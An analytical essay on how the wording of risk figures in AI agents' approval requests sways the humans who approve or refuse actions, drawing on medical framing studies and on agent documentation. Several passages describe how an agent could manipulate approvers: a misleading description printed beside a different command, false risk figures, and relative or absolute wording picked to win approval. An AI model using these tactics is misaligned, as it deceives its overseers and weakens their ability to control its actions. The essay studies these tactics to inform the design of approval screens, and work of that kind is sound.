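# How the Wording of AI-Reported Risk Affects Human Approval Decisions

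## Approval requests and the risk figures they contain

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Many agents stop before certain actions and ask a person for permission. This message is an approval request, and the person who allows or refuses the action is the approver. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026 ask for approval while the agent works. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five prominent commercial agents and found that four made frequent approval requests at least some of the time.

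An approver can rarely check everything the agent has done, so the decision rests partly on how the request describes the action and its risk. The same risk can be described truthfully in several ways, such as "two in 1,000 such updates destroy the records" or "998 in 1,000 leave the records intact". Researchers have long studied whether such differences in wording change people's decisions, but mostly with patients, doctors, judges and jurors, so applying their results to people who approve an AI agent's actions requires extrapolation.

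### Who writes an approval request

The AI company Anthropic includes a sample approval request from its coding agent, Claude Code, in its documentation. The request is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) and contains a short description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and a notice that it needs approval. The approver can accept, accept and not be asked again about commands of this kind, accept and hand later decisions to an automatic reviewer, or refuse.

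The model writes both the command and the description that the approver reads. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build their own applications on the same agent, the model passes a command, a description and a time limit to the Bash tool. The guide's sample program prints the command and the description, then asks for a y or an n. A "y" runs the command as printed, but nothing ensures that the description matches it. A model could write "Run the test suite" beside a command that deletes a folder, and the program would print both.

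*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an approval screen show the tool, file and recipient as recorded by a separate monitor, not as paraphrased by the agent. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers agents in the code editor Visual Studio Code, likewise tells approvers to review the tool's name and input parameters.

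That advice helps only people who can tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 31 of them, the approval requests showed commands but not their effects on files. Some of the commands were long and hard to read, while others were short but just as opaque. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run.

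### Four statements about risk

The Claude Code sample contains no risk figure. When a request does contain one, it may be any of four kinds, three of which can appear as percentages. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to update a company's customer database. It can work carefully, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the records, or fast, with a 2 in 1,000 chance.

The statement "This update has a 2 in 1,000 chance of destroying the records" describes the risk of an action by naming a harm and giving its probability.

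When a model's output includes "I am 95% confident that this script is correct", the remaining 5% is the chance that the script contains a mistake. The chance of losing the records may be much lower, since most mistakes might only produce an error message. To calculate it, the approver also needs to know how often a mistake destroys the records. If 4% of faulty scripts do so and correct scripts never do, the risk is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 2 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the 95% is calibrated, meaning that scripts given this level of confidence are correct 95% of the time.

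A stated accuracy, such as "This assistant's scripts were correct in 95% of tests", is an average over other tasks, some easier than the present one and some harder. The figure is the same in every request, so the approver can't tell from it that a particular update is unusual.

A risk label gives a category such as "low", either instead of a number or alongside one. OpenAI's *codex-protocol 0.63.0*, part of the code behind the company's coding agent Codex, defines an assessment of a command as a written description plus a risk level of low, medium or high. The approver cannot tell from the label where low ends and medium begins. The label can also determine whether anyone sees the request at all. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a setup in which a second AI agent reviews planned actions and can approve low-risk ones without interrupting the user. Visual Studio Code has a similar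 option, and Microsoft warns there that the model's risk assessment can be wrong.

### Equivalent wordings and the framing effect

Two descriptions are equivalent wordings when a reader can work out each from the other. The standard example is "90% survive" and "10% die". A framing effect is a difference in decisions caused by which of the equivalent wordings people saw.

A single decision can't reveal a framing effect, because nobody knows what the same person would have done with the other wording. Experimenters therefore assign the wordings to people at random and compare the groups. Suppose 80% of one group allow an action and only 60% of the other group do. Both groups had the same facts, so, chance variation aside, the decisions of at least 20 in every 100 people must depend on the wording, though the comparison doesn't show which group decided better.

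Three other faults can mislead an approver, and better phrasing fixes none of them. The number may be wrong, as when the model estimates 2 in 10,000 but the true risk is 2 in 1,000. It may be missing, as when a request mentions "a small risk", or reports only that the fast update doubles the risk (a relative risk of 2) without giving the baseline risk. Or it may be a lie, meaning that the model had the correct figure but reported a false one. A lie and an honest error look the same to the approver, but they need different remedies, because better data will not help if the model already had the correct figure.

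These faults differ from framing effects, where the reader could recover the same facts from either version. "Doubles the risk" omits the starting risk, so it could describe an increase from 1 to 2 in 1,000 or from 10% to 20%. An approver who allows the first increase when given the figures but balks at a bare "doubles the risk" may therefore be reasoning well.

An approval request can also omit information that isn't a number. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that asks to send a file called report.csv to an auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But the user had said to send only summary totals, and the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Rewording "send report.csv to the auditor" would not reveal this conflict.

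### When the riskier option is worth allowing

To say that a wording leads people astray, one needs some account of the right decision. The simplest comes from expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Call the risk under the careful option the baseline risk, p₀, and the risk under the fast option p₁. Let L be the loss if the harm occurs and b the benefit of the fast option. The careful option has an expected loss of p₀L. The fast one has an expected loss of p₁L, less the benefit b. The fast option comes out ahead when

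b > (p₁ − p₀) × L.

The term in brackets is the absolute risk difference. The rule suits a risk-neutral approver, who cares only about the average result and would pay up to $1 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000.

In the database case, if the records are worth $200,000, the careful update has an expected loss of $200 and the fast one $400. The fast update saves $300, which exceeds the extra expected loss by $100, so it passes the test. A company that made 1,000 such updates would save $300,000 by working fast and should expect one additional disaster, costing $200,000.

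If the true risk of the fast update were 2.5 in 1,000, only 0.5 in 1,000 above the model's estimate, the extra expected loss would be $300, which would cancel the update's advantage. There would then be no case for approving it, however well the request was worded.

An approver may also have good reason to reject risk neutrality. A small firm that could not survive the loss of its records might sensibly refuse to save $300 this way, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. Such a firm would find it harder to justify refusing when it reads "2 in 1,000 destroy the records" and agreeing when it reads "998 in 1,000 leave them intact". Both sentences give the same p₁, whatever the firm's attitude to risk.

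The rule also shows that an approver needs to know both risks, the size of the loss and the benefit. The model may be able to estimate the risks, but the approver or the approver's employer probably knows the value of the records better.

### How much risk is acceptable

The database case is easy because the possible losses can be compared in dollars. Many decisions involve harms that have no common unit, so someone has to judge how high a risk is too high. Courts do this in civil commitment, when they decide whether to detain a person in a psychiatric hospital because the person seems dangerous to others. *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* (1993) explains that clinicians predict violence imperfectly, but the court must still either detain the person or release them. There are four possible outcomes, since the person might or might not have been violent in either case.

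Suppose a needless detention does 1 unit of harm and a violent act after release does k units. For a person with probability p of violence, the expected harm is 1 − p from detention and pk from release. Detention therefore does less expected harm when p exceeds 1/(1 + k). A judge who thinks the two errors are equally bad would detain above 50%, and one who thinks the violent act is nine times worse would detain above 10%. Statistics can supply p but not k, which depends on how bad the judge thinks each error is.

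*Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003) reports a survey of 26 judges, who were asked which of five risk classes from an earlier study of violence they would use as the threshold for short-term commitment. Their answers varied greatly, but as a group they chose the class with a 26% likelihood of a violent act. On the arithmetic above, that amounts to treating a violent act as nearly three times as bad as a needless detention. The 26% figure is rough because the survey had so few judges and only five classes. The variation among the judges is more informative, since the same estimate would have led one judge to detain a person and another to release them.

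Legal language does little to narrow the spread. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* quotes laws and model standards that use terms such as "dangerous", "likelihood" and "a substantial risk". In *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues questioned 153 real jurors after their verdicts, and 81.7% of them considered a 15% chance of reoffending enough to count as "likely". These jurors were interpreting a word in a statute on sexual offenders, so their 15% is not directly comparable with the judges' 26%.

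None of these people were approving the actions of an AI agent, but the same logic applies. An instruction to allow "low-risk" actions leaves the threshold up to the approver or second model applying it. A company could instead set the threshold in advance, for instance by forbidding any action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying customer records. The fast update would fail this rule but pass the expected-loss rule, and neither result would rest on a factual error.

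### Why the overall approval rate says little

The approval rate is the share of requests that approvers allow. Anthropic puts it at 93% for Claude Code's manual requests, which does not necessarily mean that approvers are inattentive. If 70 of 1,000 requests should be refused, an approver who reads carefully and refuses exactly those 70 has an approval rate of 93%. An approver who reads nothing and refuses 70 at random has the same rate, but on average stops only about five of the bad requests and allows the other 65.

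Two figures are needed to tell the careful approver from the careless one. The unsafe approval rate covers only requests that approvers should have refused, and the legitimate approval rate covers only those they should have allowed. The careful approver scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, while the careless one scores about 93% on both. Hossain and colleagues report both rates because a screen can lower the unsafe approval rate by making people reject everything. In their experiment, people who saw a conventional approval request allowed 110 of 120 legitimate actions and 66 of 120 unsafe ones. The combined rate of 73% doesn't show how many of the approved actions were unsafe.

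The overall figure is even less informative when unsafe requests are rare. If one request in 100 is unsafe, the overall rates of an approver who stops every unsafe action and one who stops none differ by only one percentage point, provided they treat legitimate requests alike. The same problem arises with automatic reviewers, so *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports two separate rates for OpenAI's reviewer, which approved 99.1% of escalated actions in real traffic and denied 90.3% of constructed cases of overeager behavior.

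To calculate either rate, someone must first decide which requests should be refused. That is fairly simple when the user has stated a restriction and the action breaks it, as with the auditor's file. When the request contains a risk figure, the decision depends on the threshold. Approving the fast database update counts toward the legitimate approval rate under the expected-loss rule, but toward the unsafe approval rate at a company that forbids any risk above 1 in 1,000.

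## Relative risk and absolute risk

Both rules in the database case, the expected-loss rule and the fixed limit of 1 in 1,000, need actual probabilities, but many statements about risk give only a comparison, such as "twice as likely to destroy the records". Medical researchers have studied such comparisons for decades, because someone describing a drug can often truthfully say either that it halves a risk or that it lowers the risk by one percentage point.

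### Four ways to compare two risks

Let p₀ again be the baseline risk, and let p₁ be the risk under the action that the agent proposes. The relative risk is one divided by the other:

relative risk = p₁ / p₀

For the fast update, p₀ is 1 in 1,000 and p₁ is 2 in 1,000, so the relative risk is 2. This means working fast doubles the risk, or increases it by 100%.

When the proposed action lowers the risk, people usually report the relative risk reduction, which is the share of the baseline risk that the action removes:

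relative risk reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀

Suppose the company normally works fast and the agent proposes a careful update. The baseline risk is now 2 in 1,000, and the careful update has a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is a relative risk reduction of 50%. A 100% increase and a 50% reduction can describe the same gap because each percentage is calculated from a different baseline.

The absolute risk difference comes from subtraction:

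absolute risk difference = p₁ − p₀

The fast update raises the risk by 0.001, which is 0.1 percentage points, or one additional loss per 1,000 updates. When a treatment lowers a risk, medical writers call the size of the drop the absolute risk reduction.

The last measure turns this difference upside down. The number needed to treat is how many people must take a treatment for one of them to avoid the harm, on average. If the treatment causes harm, the same calculation gives the number needed to harm:

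number needed to treat or harm = 1 / (size of the absolute risk difference)

The number needed to harm for the fast update is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, which means one extra loss per 1,000 updates on average. In any particular run of 1,000 updates, that loss could come on the third update or not at all. A higher number needed to harm means a smaller danger.

Cochrane's systematic review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* gives an example in which 10% of untreated people break a hip over three years, compared with 5% of those who take an osteoporosis drug. The relative risk reduction is 50%, the absolute risk reduction is 5 percentage points and the number needed to treat is 20. The review words the absolute reduction as "Five per cent less would suffer a fracture". A reader could take that to mean 5% of the original 10%, which would leave 9.5% of people with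 a broken hip. Using "percentage points" prevents this mistake. Saying in an approval request that an action would cut a risk "by 5%" would be ambiguous in the same way.

### The same ratio and the opposite decision

Now suppose the database is old and fragile, so a careful update destroys the records 1 time in 10 and a fast one 2 times in 10. The records are still worth $200,000 and the fast update still saves $300.

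| | Original database | Fragile database |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of careful update (p₀) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Risk of fast update (p₁) | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 10 |
| Relative risk | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute risk difference | 0.1 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Number needed to harm | 1,000 | 10 |
| Extra expected loss | $200 | $20,000 |
| Saving | $300 | $300 |
| Decision under the expected-loss rule | allow | refuse |

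Working fast "doubles the risk" in both columns, yet the approver should allow it in one and refuse it in the other.

A little algebra shows where the decision flips. The absolute risk difference equals (relative risk − 1) × p₀, so the expected-loss rule becomes

b > (relative risk − 1) × p₀ × L.

With a relative risk of 2, a saving of $300 and a possible loss of $200,000, the fast update passes only if p₀ is below 1.5 in 1,000. An approver who knows only that the risk doubles can't tell whether p₀ for the database is below that threshold.

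The size of the ratio is also no guide to whether an action is worth taking. Multiplying a risk of 1 in 100,000 by ten adds 9 in 100,000, or $18 of expected loss, so a $300 benefit easily justifies it. Raising a 10% risk by a twentieth adds half a percentage point, or $1,000 of expected loss, which is more than the $300 benefit.

A relative risk without a baseline is therefore not an equivalent wording of the two risks. Readers could work out both risks from the baseline and any one of the other measures, or from a relative and an absolute figure together. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* (Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues, 2022) presents a teaching tool that uses bowel cancer screening as an example. The screening test has a relative risk reduction of 25% and an absolute risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Since 0.1 points is a quarter of the baseline risk, the baseline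 is 0.4%, and screening lowers the risk to 0.3%.

The absolute risk difference and the number needed to harm are equivalent, and neither includes the baseline. A risk-neutral approver doesn't need the baseline, since the expected-loss rule uses only the difference. But a company that limits total risk to 1 in 1,000 does need it, because "adds 1 in 1,000" could mean a total of 2 in 1,000 or 200 in 1,000.

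Researchers do not always make this distinction. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, list two separate risks, a relative difference and an absolute difference as possible formats and comment that "all these formats express the same information". That is true only when the reader also has the baseline. Edwards, Elwyn and colleagues (2001), in *Presenting Risk Information*, more carefully separate framing, which keeps the choice logically equivalent, from other changes to the information that may not. The distinction matters for the experiments below because, if people react differently to "doubles the risk" and "from 1 to 2 in 1,000", some of them may have guessed the missing baseline incorrectly.

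### How relative figures affect the appeal of a benefit

*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports an online randomized trial with 2,978 adults, most of them in North America or Norway. The volunteers imagined that a doctor had offered them statins, pills that lower cholesterol, to prevent heart disease. They would have to take one every day and pay $50 a month. Each person first rated how much they would mind getting heart disease, paying the money and taking the pills, then saw one of six descriptions of the benefit, chosen at random. All six were based on the same numbers. Statins cut a ten-year risk of 6% by 30%, to 4.2%, which is an absolute reduction of 1.8 percentage points.

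Among people who saw the relative risk reduction, 74% decided to take the pills, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw absolute figures.

This trial is unusually useful because people rated what they cared about. Under every format, those who feared heart disease more and minded the pills and the cost less were more likely to accept. But the relative figure raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points whatever their priorities. For someone a quarter of the way up the scale from reluctant to keen, the researchers' model predicts 66% acceptance with the relative figure and 46% with an absolute one. For someone three-quarters of the way up, it predicts 84% and 63%. So a fairly reluctant person who saw the relative figure was slightly more likely to accept than a fairly keen person who saw an absolute one.

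People's confidence ratings did not reveal this. In the relative group, 62% rated their confidence in the decision at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 56% to 62% in the other groups. Chance could explain the difference.

The volunteers were self-selected and highly educated (63% had spent at least 17 years in education), and they were deciding about imaginary pills. But other experiments with ordinary patients found similar results. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) cites a study by Hux and Naylor in which 88% of family practice patients were willing to take a cholesterol drug after reading a relative figure, compared with 42% after reading an absolute one.

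*What do we know about communicating risk* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar result for high blood pressure. In a postal survey of patients at a single UK general practice, about a third of whom had high blood pressure, few would have refused treatment when they read its relative risk reduction. But 23% would have refused when they read the absolute risk reduction, 32% when they read the number needed to treat, and 56% when they read the patient's own probability of benefiting. That probability is roughly the absolute risk reduction in other words, so the choice among absolute figures also seems to have mattered a good deal.

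Pooled results suggest that this second difference is usually smaller. In a 2011 review summarized on Cochrane's website, Akl and colleagues combined 83 comparisons from 35 studies. They measured effects in standard deviations so that studies with different questionnaires could be compared. The relative risk reduction was 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive than the absolute one (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of the people who saw the absolute figure. Understanding was almost the same with either figure, differing by 0.02 standard deviations.

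Akl and colleagues also compared the absolute risk reduction with the number needed to treat. People thought the reduction was larger, by 0.79 standard deviations, when they saw the absolute risk reduction, but the two formats were about equally persuasive, with a difference of only 0.05. These two formats give the same information, whereas relative and absolute reductions do so only when the baseline accompanies them. The large effect on persuasion therefore appears between formats that can differ in content, as one would expect if a missing baseline causes part of the effect.

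The more recent review by Benda and colleagues covers only lay people. It includes 17 findings on whether relative figures lead to stronger intentions to act than a pair of absolute risks or the difference between them. Relative figures led to stronger intentions in 14 of these findings, and the other three showed no statistically significant difference. Benda and colleagues rate this evidence as strong. The two reviews probably share many experiments, since both teams searched the same medical databases over overlapping years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews would be. The size of the effect varies widely between experiments, partly because researchers have worded the relative and absolute versions in different ways.

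A more serious limitation is that these results mostly reflect what people said they would do. None of the comparisons that Akl and colleagues found measured what people actually did. An approver's click is a real decision with an immediate result, and approvers may take more care over it, or much less, than people take over a questionnaire about a hypothetical illness.

Medical training doesn't seem to protect people from being swayed by how a risk is presented. Akl and colleagues found no differences overall between health professionals and consumers, and Moore and colleagues also note that presentation affects the responses of people other than patients. An engineer who reviews an agent's commands every day may have more in common with a health professional, who deals with treatment risks at work, than with a patient, and has no obvious reason to be less susceptible.

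### How relative figures affect the alarm about a harm

Most of those experiments describe a benefit. An approval request often has to describe a harm, and there the relative figure works against approval.

Hembroff and colleagues surveyed 952 randomly selected adults in Michigan by telephone. Interviewers asked them to imagine a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease, and a daily medicine that would greatly reduce her chances of getting it. Of those surveyed, 66.8% said they would recommend that she take it. The interviewers then told a random half of the sample about a harm. Some heard that the medicine would "double her risk of breast cancer", and others heard that it would increase the risk "from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000".

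When the risk was described as "double", the share who recommended the medicine fell by more than two-thirds, to below about 22%. It fell by less when the risk was given in absolute figures.

The other half of the sample was told that the medicine also reduced the risk of heart disease, either "by more than half" or "from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500". Support rose. The format made no apparent difference, which is inconsistent with the reviews. Hembroff and colleagues suggest that the absolute figures may have matched what people already believed about heart disease. Most respondents had also approved of the medicine before they heard about this benefit, which left fewer people for either wording to persuade.

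Hembroff and colleagues regard the reactions to "double" as departures from rational choice. That seems too harsh, as they partly concede in their discussion, because the respondents had no baseline and had to supply one. Someone who believes that 5% of women in the friend's position will get breast cancer is right to worry about 10%. The belief may be badly wrong, and Hembroff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people exaggerated their risk of cancer, but the reasoning from it is sound. Telling such a person "1 in 10,000" would help, but telling them to think harder would not.

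Next, the interviewers gave everyone the half of the information they had not yet heard. In absolute terms, the medicine was clearly beneficial. Per 10,000 women, it would prevent 30 cases of heart disease and cause one of breast cancer, as well as protecting them against the bone disease. In relative terms, it looks less favorable, because "double" sounds at least as big as "more than half". When both figures were relative, most people's earlier support for the medicine disappeared. When both were absolute, twice as many people recommended it. When the harm was absolute and the benefit relative, support returned almost to its original level.

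Zacher and colleagues describe a 1995 warning in the UK that a newer type of contraceptive pill increased the risk of life-threatening blood clots by 100%. The absolute change was from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Women became afraid, distrust of the pill spread, and more unwanted pregnancies ended in abortion. No group of women received the absolute figures instead, so it is unknown how much of this reaction came from the wording. But the case illustrates that refusing a small risk can lead to other harms, which an alarming description of that risk leaves out.

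### Which figure would help an agent win approval

These studies involved patients, doctors and members of the public, and none tested requests from AI agents. If approvers react similarly, an agent would win approval most often by describing an action's harm in absolute terms and its benefit in relative terms.

Suppose a careful update costs $500 and a fast one $200. To win approval for the fast update, the agent could write that it "cuts the cost by 60% and adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk". To win approval for the careful update, the agent could write that it "halves the risk of losing the records for just $300 more". Both statements are true, but they steer the approver toward different updates.

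The choice between relative and absolute figures changes the impression most when the harm is rare. The relative change is the absolute change divided by the baseline risk, and since a baseline risk is less than 1, the relative figure is always larger. It is twice as large when the baseline is 1 in 2 and a thousand times as large when the baseline is 1 in 1,000, so a change of 0.1 percentage points from that lower baseline is a relative change of 100%. A single action by a well-tested agent presumably has a low risk of destroying a database or leaking customer records, so approval requests tend to involve the rare harms for which the choice of figure matters most.

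Wording that makes approval more likely does not always mislead. In the original database case, working fast is worth the risk, and "adds 0.1 percentage points" gives the approver the quantity the decision depends on. "Doubles the risk" would make refusal more likely, and each refusal it caused would cost the company $100 on average. An employer who banned whatever wording raised the approval rate would ban the better wording in this case. A relative description of harm may lower the unsafe approval rate, but it may also lower the legitimate approval rate, and no experiment on medicines shows which would fall further among people approving AI actions.

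That defense does not apply to benefits stated as percentages. The approver could just as easily read that the fast update saves $300 as that it "cuts the cost by 60%," and the expected-loss rule requires the dollar amount.

### When a relative figure is useful

Relative figures have a scientific advantage because they often vary less between groups of people than absolute figures do. Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008) point out in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* that this may be why medical journals use them so much. According to Zacher and colleagues, for example, statins reduce the risk of a first heart attack by about 20% whatever a patient's other risk factors. That is a reduction of about 2 percentage points for a patient with a 10% risk, and about 0.2 points for a patient with a 1% risk. A leaflet with one absolute figure would therefore be wrong for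 most of its readers, whereas any reader who knew their own baseline risk could work out their approximate benefit from the relative figure.

Relative risk could also be stable across settings for AI agents. If tests at many companies showed that agents lose databases twice as often when they work fast, each company could estimate its own risk by doubling its baseline rate. But this stability is an empirical finding about particular drugs, and it may not hold for agents. Skipping a check may double the risk on one system and multiply it by fifty on another.

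Sometimes only the relative figure is available. Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, defend its use where absolute risks are hard to calculate or differ from person to person. According to the US health authority figures they cite, the COVID-19 death rate was four times higher among people in their thirties than among those aged 18 to 29, and 600 times higher among people aged 85 and over. Such a comparison helps in deciding whom to protect first, even if nobody knows an individual's risk.

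An approver, however, usually has to decide whether to allow one particular action, and a relative risk can sometimes settle that even when the baseline is unknown. In the database case, the fast update is worth allowing whenever the baseline, the careful update's failure rate, is below 1.5 in 1,000. If the agent can say only that this rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the fast update is worth allowing across the whole range. If the range extends to 1 in 100, the approver needs better information before deciding. Showing the range would be more honest than saying only "doubles the risk", but its effect on decisions is unknown. Benda and colleagues found no experiments on how to present uncertainty about a difference between two risks.

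Another argument for relative figures is that people may not pay much attention to their size. Sorensen and colleagues interviewed 1,519 Danes aged 40 or over about an imaginary drug against heart attacks. They chose its relative risk reduction at random from 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. At 10%, 49% of people said they would take it. At every higher level, between 58% and 60% did, so the largest reductions do not seem to have been much more persuasive than 20%.

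However, the same result is a problem for anyone who wants approvers to weigh the size of a risk reduction. An agent proposing a safeguard that cuts risk by 20% might get as much credit as one proposing a safeguard that cuts it by 60%. The interviews also give little reason to expect people to notice when a baseline is missing. About 76% of interviewees said they had no difficulty understanding the size of the effect, and the share was practically the same whether or not they had heard a baseline, even though a relative reduction has no definite size without one.

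Sorensen and colleagues mention one comparison that goes against the general pattern. About 80% of people accepted a drug in a similarly designed study that used the number needed to treat, compared with roughly 60% in their own study. The comparison wasn't randomized, and small differences in how the two surveys described the disease or the drug could explain the gap, so the randomized trials deserve more weight. Still, it suggests that presenting a relative figure isn't enough to get people to accept a proposal they find unattractive for other reasons.

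People may also respond less to the number when the outcome is frightening. Heard and Rakow showed 85 students identical graphs of relative risks and labeled the outcome either lung cancer or a car crash. The students rated the cancer risks as higher, but ratings rose less from the low to the high risk level for cancer than for car crashes. In a second study, with 100 participants, the difference was larger when people read a single written statement, which is more like an approval request, than when they saw a graph.

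Absolute probabilities can have the same problem. Heard and Rakow describe an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For avoiding a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Giving approvers absolute instead of relative figures would therefore not guarantee that they respond sensibly to the probability of something they dread.

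### What happens when the request includes the baseline

An agent could write that the fast update "doubles the risk, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000". This wording gives the approver everything they need to know about the two risks, which is why medical reporting guidelines recommend including both relative and absolute figures. However, there is only weak evidence that it leads to the same decisions as the absolute figures alone.

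Benda and colleagues conclude that a relative risk reduction strengthens people's intentions to act, whether it appears alone or with other statistics. They also cite a well-conducted experiment in which all participants saw the percentage risks with and without a treatment, and some also saw the relative reduction. The extra figure made the treatment seem more effective, although anyone could have calculated it from the percentages. The two versions are equivalent wordings, so a missing baseline can't explain the difference.

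People may also respond to the ratio when the absolute difference stays the same. Sorensen and colleagues report an earlier study by Gyrd-Hansen and others that kept the absolute benefit constant and varied the baseline risk. More people accepted the treatment when the baseline risk was lower, which made the relative reduction larger. This is a mistake under the expected-loss rule. A safeguard that lowers a risk from 2 to 1 in 1,000 prevents one loss per 1,000 actions, and so does one that lowers it from 101 to 100 in 1,000, but the first could be advertised as a 50% reduction and the second only as about 1%.

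In the Danish interviews, giving people the baseline risk made hardly any difference. Half had heard that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years, which shows how small the possible benefit was. About 57% of this group accepted the drug, against 58% of those who had heard only that their risk was "slightly increased". The test was not ideal, because the baseline was for deaths from heart attacks while the reduction was for heart attacks, so even a careful respondent couldn't combine the two exactly. People who heard "slightly increased" may also have assumed a risk of about 1% anyway.

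Many people would struggle with the calculation in any case. Zacher and colleagues tested their teaching tool on 22 people, 14 of them health professionals. They became more critical of claims about treatments, but some still had trouble working out the figures. An approver with a queue of requests is unlikely to multiply a baseline by a ratio, so a request that includes "1 in 1,000" and "doubles" is more useful if it also includes "2 in 1,000".

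Even without a ratio, the same risk can be worded in different ways. In two experiments by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, which the 2025 review includes, people were less concerned about side effects when they saw a baseline and the additional cases than when they saw two totals. For example, "10 in 100, plus 3 more" caused less concern than "10 in 100" beside "13 in 100". An agent trying to get its fast update approved could therefore write "1 in 1,000, plus 1 more" instead of stating the total, 2 in 1,000.

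## Survival and mortality wording

An agent that states the total risk of the fast update still has to choose which outcome to name. It can use negative wording, which gives the chance of the bad outcome ("2 in 1,000 such updates destroy the records"), or positive wording, which gives the chance of the good one ("998 in 1,000 leave the records intact"). Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on equivalent wordings like these since 1981, nearly all about medicine, money or public health.

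### Three effects called framing

In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998), Levin, Schneider and Gaeth sorted these experiments into three kinds. The effects differ in size and probably in cause, so evidence for one kind of effect is only weak support for another.

Attribute framing means describing one feature of one thing in either positive or negative terms. Ground beef can be described as 75% lean or 25% fat, and an AI system's answers as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality* (2008), describe a medical version in which people imagine having a terrible disease and decide whether to accept a treatment. More people accept it when they read that its five-year survival rate is 80% than when they read that its five-year mortality rate is 20%.

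In risky-choice framing, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and the experimenter words both options as gains or both as losses.

Goal framing applies to messages that urge someone to act, by stressing either the gain from acting ("If you install this patch, the server will be protected") or the loss from not acting ("If you don't install this patch, the server will stay exposed"). These two sentences are not strictly equivalent, because the first leaves open what happens without the patch.

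Most approval requests resemble attribute framing because the approver reads about one action with one probability of harm and says yes or no. Goal framing applies when the agent argues for its action, and risky-choice framing applies when the request also gives a sure loss from refusing. If the database request listed a $300 cost for refusing the fast update, the approver would weigh a sure loss against a small chance of a much larger one.

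The evidence is weakest for goal framing. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites meta-analyses that estimated its effect at about 0.10 standard deviations and often found no statistically significant effect. For attribute framing, Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis, which pooled 76 results from 25 studies of food. Positive wording improved attitudes to the food by 0.82 standard deviations but intentions by only 0.05. If approvers reacted like these consumers, positive wording would make them think better of an action without making them much more likely to allow it.

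Many articles about "framing" study differences of emphasis, such as presenting government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as an expense, rather than equivalent wordings. Kühberger mentions a count of 380 papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% studied differences of emphasis and only about 20% studied equivalent wordings. A difference of emphasis can bring up a new consideration, and people may have good reason to respond to it.

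### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and Sox, together with the psychologist Amos Tversky, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 424 physicians and 491 graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer. They had to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some of them read how many of every 100 people survive:

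| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after the treatment period | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read that 10, 32 and 66 patients had died by the same points with surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 with radiation.

In the combined results reported in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986), 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. The framing effect was 26 percentage points.

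All three groups found surgery more attractive when its outcomes were described in terms of survival rather than mortality. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students with statistical training than among patients, so professional knowledge did not visibly protect against it, as was also the case with relative risks.

McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery appealed more to respondents when the treatments were named. The word "surgery" adds information, because people know things about operations that aren't in the survival figures, so this difference is not a framing effect.

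Tversky and Kahneman suggest that reducing the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The five-year figures may also matter, because surgery has 34 survivors to radiation's 22 (55% more) but 66 deaths to radiation's 78 (only 15% fewer). People who respond to ratios, as many did in the drug experiments, would therefore lean toward surgery after reading about survival and toward radiation after reading about death.

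An agent comparing two plans could exploit this by choosing which rate to report. If its preferred plan fails 1 time in 100 and the alternative 3 times in 100, reporting failure rates makes the preferred plan look three times as good, while reporting success rates of 99% and 97% makes the plans look much alike.

### The same risk and opposite commitment decisions

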